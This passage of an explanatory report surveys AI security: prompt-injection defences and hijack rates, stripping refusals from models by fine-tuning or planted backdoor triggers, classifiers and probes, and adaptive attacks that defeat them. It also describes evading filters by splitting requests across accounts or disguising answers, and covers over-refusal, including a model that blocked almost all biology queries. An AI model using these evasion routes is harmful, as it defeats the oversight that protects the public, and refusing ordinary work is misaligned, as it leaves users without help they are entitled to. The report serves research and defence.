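3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before sending the floor plan, it checks a security rule. For example, private documents may go to an address taken from an email only if the user confirms it.

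A planted instruction to delete the user's files now has no effect, because the model that reads it has no tools and the program has no step that deletes anything. The structure of the task is fixed before any untrusted text arrives, which is the closest that agents have come to the parameterised query. The planted text can still change the value that comes back, such as the address, so the design needs the rule in step 3.

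On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-type tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Part of the loss comes from the design itself. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's latest email requires, nobody can write the program before reading the email. Someone also has to write the security rules, and poor rules will either let bad actions through or keep interrupting the user.

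CaMeL also does not protect the content of an answer. A CaMeL agent that summarised the bread recipe could still recommend the flour, because the planted sentence can influence the model that reads the recipe and writes the summary.

### The rates in Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models do on safety tests (Gray Swan, 2026). It reports on 78 models and has 17 benchmarks, one of which measures resistance to hidden instructions. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

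Press accounts give these probabilities that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds:

| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

The figure for Kimi comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The others also appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. The tracker's front page lists the benchmark but not these rates, so they lack direct confirmation from Gray Swan. Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones.

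Gray Swan has commercial interests in this field, since it tests models privately for AI developers and sells security products. It says it pays for the public tests itself, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, but not the one for hidden instructions, on which its Nemotron model had the worst result.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* explains the 2.3% rate as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks, not the share of web pages that will hijack the agent. If every attack had the same chance and the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 0.16% of the time. An agent that read 100 hostile pages would then have a 14% chance of being hijacked at least once, and one that read 1,000 would have a 79% chance. But most pages are harmless. If one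 page in 1,000 were hostile, an agent that read 10,000 pages would meet about ten hostile ones and have about a 1.5% chance of being hijacked. For Nemotron, the same calculation gives a 17% success rate for each attack, so an agent that read four hostile pages would more likely than not be hijacked.

These numbers are only illustrations, because the attempts are not independent. The July results that Schneier quotes include success rates for a single attempt, which makes it possible to check:

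| Model | One attempt | Within 15, if independent | Within 15, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than independence predicts, by more than rounding can explain, probably because successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios. In an extreme case, if a model always failed in one scenario out of 50 and never in the others, the rate would be 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 15.

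Clustering can also increase risk outside a benchmark. If an agent's daily work resembles the scenario that always fails, its risk is far above the average. An attacker who finds wording that works can copy it to thousands of pages, and it may then work on every user of the same model and on other models too. Zou reports that 15–50% of the attacks in Gray Swan's competitions transferred between models, a higher rate than for most computed suffixes.

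The choice of attacks and scenarios also strongly affects the rates. The July benchmark used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and the tracker now refers to a version 2.0, so a change between July and December may come from the test rather than the models. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight leading models as workplace agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the two best models in the tracker. Both benchmarks come from companies that sell security services and so have a reason to look for high failure rates. But an attacker would look for the same weak points, and a low failure rate on one benchmark doesn't show that an agent with different tools and documents is equally safe.

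## Removing safeguards from a model one controls

Jailbreaks and prompt injections work on a model as its provider runs it. Someone who controls the model can instead modify it, after which a plain request may be enough to get harmful output.

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters and monitoring, and can remove the model's refusals with only slightly more work. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone even the best safety training.

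Fine-tuning can remove safeguards because an attacker can use the same method as the developer, but with training examples that comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them. The attacker has much less to teach, because the model already learned the underlying capabilities in pre-training. If refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as experiments on Llama 2 suggest, the attacker may only have to change how answers begin. Someone with the parameters can also erase the refusal direction without any training.

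### Ten examples and twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's paid service. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca and Dolly are public sets of ordinary instructions and answers.

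| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become more compliant in general.

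The harmless datasets had a smaller effect, but a well-meaning developer could easily miss it. A company might fine-tune a model as a tutor for schoolchildren and check that it teaches well, but never test whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or that practice at being helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse.

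These models are old, but Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that small amounts of training data can still shift a model's safety behaviour without making it less useful, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt*.

### When the provider does the training

OpenAI never released GPT-3.5 Turbo's parameters, yet the model's safeguards were as cheap to remove as Llama 2's. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) concludes that offering a fine-tuning service brings a closed model's risk profile closer to an open model's.

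The provider does have options that the publisher of a downloadable model lacks. It can inspect the customer's data, add its own examples and test the result. Qi and colleagues tried all three and found that each had weaknesses:

- **Inspecting the data.** OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17% of 100 harmful requests and 21% of the answers that went with them. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged all 100 examples. But no tool flagged a different set of ten examples, which contained nothing openly harmful and trained the model to put obedience first. After training on those, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 87.3%.
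- **Adding safety examples.** Mixing 100 refusals into the 100 harmful examples reduced the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. This was a large improvement, but the original model's rate was 1.8%.
- **Testing the result.** A customer can hide the damage behind a backdoor. One such model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the test instructions, and to 63.3% when the researchers added the trigger.

The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publication, so its service may have changed since. A provider can also keep filters around a fine-tuned model, watch how the customer uses it and shut it down. The developer of a downloadable model has to build any protection into the parameters before release.

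### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If fine-tuning recovers capabilities a model already has, one solution is never to teach the model those capabilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with knowledge related to biological weapons. The work came from EleutherAI, which builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

1. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.
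2. They flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pre-training set.
3. In a milder version, a small classifier read the flagged documents for the last stage of pre-training and put back those it judged harmless.
4. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

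Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

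The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. One of those safeguards is circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

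Ten thousand steps is still little protection in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think the shortage of good training data may be a bigger obstacle, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Nobody has measured how much data a real attacker would need or how good it must be.

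Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a model could answer either from memory or from a passage in its input. The filtered models did well when given the passage, because they lacked the facts but could still read. Adding circuit breaking prevented much of this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. Supplying a passage gives an attacker limited help, since someone who already has the right one can read it without a model. However, human experts find answers online more easily than novices do, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether large models with expert knowledge have the same advantage over filtered ones.

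Filtering training data also suits some harms better than others. It suits virology, which depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Abusive language doesn't depend on such facts, and other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes made their models easier to jailbreak. Hacking raises a different problem, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

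A more limited filter achieved little in a commercial model. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous content and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After removing both models' refusals, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data leaves a lot to learn from, so this doesn't contradict the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which removed every flagged document. But those experiments used small models that could not hold a conversation, and it is uncertain how well strict filtering would work in a model as capable as gpt-oss.

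### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to teach the model the usual refusals but make them hard to train away. An early version was the "self-destructing model", which Stanford HAI described in 2023. During training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model's parameters to make that fine-tuning less effective. In a small experiment, an attacker who tried to repurpose the model did little better than one starting from random parameters.

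Later defences have mostly failed when other people tested them. Developers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues find that the best one withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning under independent attack.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) carried out the broadest comparison, *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, including harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning and direct changes to the activations. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging. They scored how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answered harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

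The researchers counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. Without this rule, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful was one whose score on that test had fallen from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded complies with every request, but its answers may contain too little correct information to help anyone.

Even with the rule, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored similarly in a shorter test. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences. The most resistant of these was trained with TAR, a method that simulates attacks, which lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended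 model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format.

Some defences helped against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. But under a full-strength attack, no version of Booster or TAR in this part of the study brought the score below 0.82. These methods might therefore limit accidental damage, or help a provider that screens most harmful data out of its fine-tuning service, but they would not stop a determined person with a downloaded copy of the model.

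*TamperBench* tested refusal-based defences but not filtered models, so filtering remains the more promising of the two approaches. The evidence for this is less independent than it looks, because Stephen Casper co-wrote *TamperBench*, *Deep Ignorance* and the survey of open problems.

### Attacking one's own model before release

Since no safeguard built into a model's parameters is reliable, a developer can assume that all of them will fail and measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. For that test, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch.

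Researchers first rewarded a model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The retrained version scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this ability. However, the retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

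Retraining gpt-oss made little difference to its hacking ability. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general problems such as wasting time or giving up too early. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor the closed model o3 completed an attack without hints.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model already available. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's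 internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field even after this training.

The result is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because the training data was fairly small and the researchers did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself, on a model it wanted to release. Even so, in a survey first circulated in 2025, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release.

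Part of OpenAI's case for release was that comparable open models already existed, so gpt-oss added little risk. Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that small increases can add up across releases. If five releases each raise the best open model's score on a dangerous task by 4 points, each developer can truthfully say that its model added little, but the score has risen by 20 points. Developers therefore also need a limit on absolute capability, regardless of which models are already available.

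### A release that nobody can undo

Open weights make some research possible. The work on refusal directions and on detecting backdoors needed models whose parameters researchers could read and change, and the release of DeepSeek R1 gave independent safety researchers a model close to the frontier. A hospital or a security team can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the provider, adapt it to its work and rely on it not to change. Supporters also value open models because they keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

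The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that the release is permanent. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

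Before fully releasing a model, a developer can give a small group access and watch for unexpected uses. It can also keep part of the model on its own servers, though this makes the model slower, and it isn't clear how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing part. Both measures give the developer more time to find problems, but neither lets it recall the model after full release.

How much danger a release adds depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4–7 months for cyber capabilities, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested two leading open models on 70 short tasks and in simulated networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack on a company.

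| Open model | Short tasks | Simulated company network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not the best of its time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests. It made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

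AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. That period could change in length. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will make similar ones.

AISI also warns against applying the estimate to capabilities other than cyber. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a general gap of four to eight months, but that figure came from other organisations' data. The gap in biology could be quite different, especially if a developer had strictly filtered its training data.

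## Filters and monitoring around the model

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can surround it with safeguards that customers can't remove by training the model further. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes these safeguards and their limits in its report on "frontier mitigations".

### What each layer can detect

An input classifier screens a request before the model answers it, so it has to predict the answer's content from the request alone. It can therefore miss a request whose meaning becomes clear only after the model decodes it or puts scattered pieces together.

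An output classifier checks the model's answer, however the request was worded. Because chatbots display text as they generate it, the classifier has to keep checking the answer as it grows and cut it off if it turns harmful. It can miss a harmful answer that makes sense only alongside the request, for example if the user has told the model to call each chemical by the name of a food.

For either job, a developer can give a general language model written instructions, which is quick to set up but slow and expensive to run on every message. A model fine-tuned for the job usually costs less to run but takes longer to develop. Ordinary software that searches for fixed patterns is faster than either, but it misses anything that depends on context.

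A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes the main model's activations as input instead of the text. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs almost no extra compute, and it may detect a problem when the text looks harmless. Developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model, and it may do poorly on examples unlike those in its training data.

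A check across a whole conversation can catch gradual approaches such as Crescendo. The provider needs account-level monitoring to connect separate conversations, but this doesn't link several accounts held by the same person. Stored records can reveal patterns that the real-time classifiers missed, but often only after the user has received the answer, and they reduce users' privacy. Human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than software, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations.

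With verified access, a provider can confirm a researcher's identity and purpose, then loosen the filters for that person. This fails if an approved user has bad intentions or loses control of the account, so the Forum suggests requiring approved users to follow good security practices and watching their accounts for unusual activity.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A classifier produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which to act. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

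- harmful requests flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95;
- harmless requests flagged: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000;
- total flags: about 10,095, of which 0.94% are harmful.

As in the scan for backdoored add-ons, false alarms outnumber real finds because harmful cases are rare. Refusing 10,000 harmless requests out of 10 million may be acceptable, but closing an account after a single flag would not be, since more than 99% of the flags are mistakes. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flag, they would need about 840 hours to find the 95 harmful requests.

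Suppose the provider lowers the threshold so that the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would then stop four more harmful requests and block about 90,000 more harmless ones. That would be a bad trade-off if the harmful requests were for insulting poems, but perhaps a good one if they were for help with a biological weapon.

Attackers can also try again. If the classifier misses 5% of attempts, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. But 19 flags from one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than one flag, which is a good reason to combine classifiers with account monitoring. Even repeated flags are not conclusive, because a legitimate user such as a toxicologist may ask about poisons all day and set off many false alarms.

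### When defenders and attackers ask for the same thing

In cybersecurity, a request to find weaknesses in a program may come from its maintainer or from someone planning to break in. The wording can be identical, so even a filter that understood text perfectly could not always tell the two apart.

In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of request that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 are meant to distinguish:

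| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing code that exploits a vulnerability | Block until there are better controls on who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
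| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing malware to see how it works | Allow |

Security professionals do much of the high-risk work every day. Anthropic says the difference between their work and a crime is who does it and with what authorisation, which a classifier can't establish from the text. Some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, also have regular defensive uses, but Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers much more than defenders.

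The line between high and low risk also depends on other companies' models. A request to find a vulnerability counts as high-risk if widely available models could not easily find it, so the same request can become low-risk when those models improve.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a precaution it calls a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A request therefore has to look very clearly safe to get through. This is the lower threshold in the worked example. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material that was probably harmless anyway.

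Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, which led to its temporary suspension. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. To make these false alarms less disruptive, Anthropic sends blocked requests to a less capable model instead of leaving the user without a response.

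The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* illustrated this with the question "What is protein?" In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

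Anthropic attributes the reduction to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones, and says the classifier still generally catches harmful content. The announcement doesn't give the rate of harmful requests missed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a smaller safety margin.

Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which makes it unusable for much professional research. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers verified professionals several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Selected organisations that do defensive security work can use Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

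### Building classifiers from written rules

Anthropic's classifiers build on a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described in four steps:

1. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and obtaining restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers that cover the list.
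3. Other programs translate and reword these examples, apply known jailbreak techniques to them and generate new attacks.
4. The developers fine-tune an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, together with a large amount of harmless text. At every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful.

If a new threat appears, developers can change the list and generate new training data.

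The paper's best-known results come from two systems. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, and the researchers estimate that they spent at least 3,000 hours in total, and probably about 4,700.

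None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant used several jailbreaks to answer six questions in detail similar to the unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to use.

Many of the partial successes exploited the scoring rather than the classifiers. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got the model to write very long answers that happened to mention enough points on the marking scheme. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

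The researchers then built a more practical system, with smaller classifiers and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. They looked for the combination of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. For example, the system could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations.

This system blocked 95% of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, although the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

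Human attackers spent 3,000 hours testing a system that was too strict to deploy. The system with the low refusal rate faced only automated attacks.

### Classifiers that read both sides of a conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) began with attacks that had defeated a later version of this design. Some got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through harmless material and having the model reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not interpret it.

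These tricks also make the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The loss varies, so an attacker may find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request as the model writes. A codeword that looks innocent in the answer is easier to recognise alongside the request that defined it. This classifier needed 50% more compute than the two it replaced, so the researchers then used a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because a flag leads to a closer check instead of a refusal.

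In the final system, a linear probe does the first check. For one open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, they average the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token isn't enough to flag a harmless answer. They also give more weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest. Otherwise, training would penalise the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless when the conversation later turns harmful.

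The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which would be 550,000 of the 10 million requests in the worked example. The system then combines the two scores.

The table compares the four versions. A "serious jailbreak" is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Costs are relative to the earlier classifiers, not to the model they guard.

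| Version | Serious jailbreaks | Red-team queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Classifier cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two-stage check with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

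The fall in computation is large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is less certain because red teams found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, red teams would find about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but the red teams' questions and payments also changed between versions.

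Cunningham and colleagues report a final refusal rate of 0.05%, based on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 ending on 1 January 2026. At that rate, a service would refuse 5,000 of every 10 million requests. They compare this rate with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, but the oldest version in their own comparison refused 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design.

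The figure of zero for the two-stage check also covers only the paid red-teaming programme. Outside the programme, experts found universal jailbreaks for that version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

### When several layers fail together

Adding layers of defense helps most when the layers fail on different attempts. Suppose 1,000 jailbreak attempts reach a system whose model would answer 100 of them and whose filter would miss 50. About five attempts succeed if the two kinds of failure are unrelated, but 50 succeed if the filter misses only attempts that the model would answer.

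The filter and the model it guards are likely to share some weaknesses, because developers often make the filter from a similar language model. Sharma and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their prototype's classifiers from the same model that the classifiers guarded. Combining different kinds of filter can reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks.

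Another weakness is that each layer needs something harmful to detect, and a user can split a harmful task into harmless questions. Suppose a user wants a forecast from the chatbot that must never discuss the weather. The user asks what a falling barometer means, then in a new conversation what happens when moist air rises, and from another account how wind direction relates to approaching storms. The user combines the answers into a forecast that exists only in their own notes. Because each question is school physics, the provider would have to block school physics to prevent this.

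The Frontier Model Forum lists splitting a harmful request into separate questions, within or across accounts, as a weakness of language models used as filters. Account monitoring can connect the questions, and identity checks make it harder to open more accounts, but neither helps if the user asks another company's model some of the questions. Splitting does take some expertise, because the user has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. This is hardest for the novices who would gain most from a model's help.

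Adaptive attacks are a more general problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that earlier tests had mostly reused old attacks or run general-purpose ones with little computing power.

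In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes inputs, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the highest-scoring inputs to produce the next batch. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Spotlighting, which marks text by its source, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.
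- A model trained to resist prompt injection went from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark.
- Circuit breaking failed against every harmful request in the test.
- Three of the four separate detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

MELON, another of the defences, runs an agent a second time with a different task and looks for actions that recur when they should not. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Hiding the design therefore helped a little, but not enough to make the defence reliable.

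The four detectors were designed for prompt injection, and at least three were small models. The 12 defences did not include Constitutional Classifiers. The automated attack received each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would not normally reveal. Human participants had less information, but together they broke every defence in the scenarios where the researchers compared them with the automated attack. The automated attack succeeded 69% of the time in those scenarios.

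Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort each attack took, so their results don't show that the defences are easy to break, only that it can be done. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. In the one case where a serious jailbreak of Anthropic's final system was found, a skilled attacker needed 30 hours. A classifier that takes that long to break will stop many people who would try for only ten minutes.

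### Refusing too little and too much

A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing every request, so *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, measures both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. Experts wrote 500 public prompts, and more private ones, designed to elicit help with weapons, political violence or crime. Each has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it.

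For each harmful prompt, three language models answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains usable help. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers, decided by majority. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard includes these results for models available by mid-2025:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
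|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with extended reasoning | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are the clearest example of the trade-off between helping with harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. But Claude 4 Opus did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures, so reducing one error doesn't always increase the other. Moving a threshold alone trades one error for the other, while a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can make fewer of both.

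The over-refusal scores are not comparable with the 0.05% for Anthropic's classifiers, because FORTRESS uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while most real traffic is far from borderline. Its risk score also weights every question equally, so a minor detail can matter as much as a crucial one. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a follow-up that includes Korean models, weights the questions by the severity of the harm.

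Newer models still differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 of them using Youden's J, which here is:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

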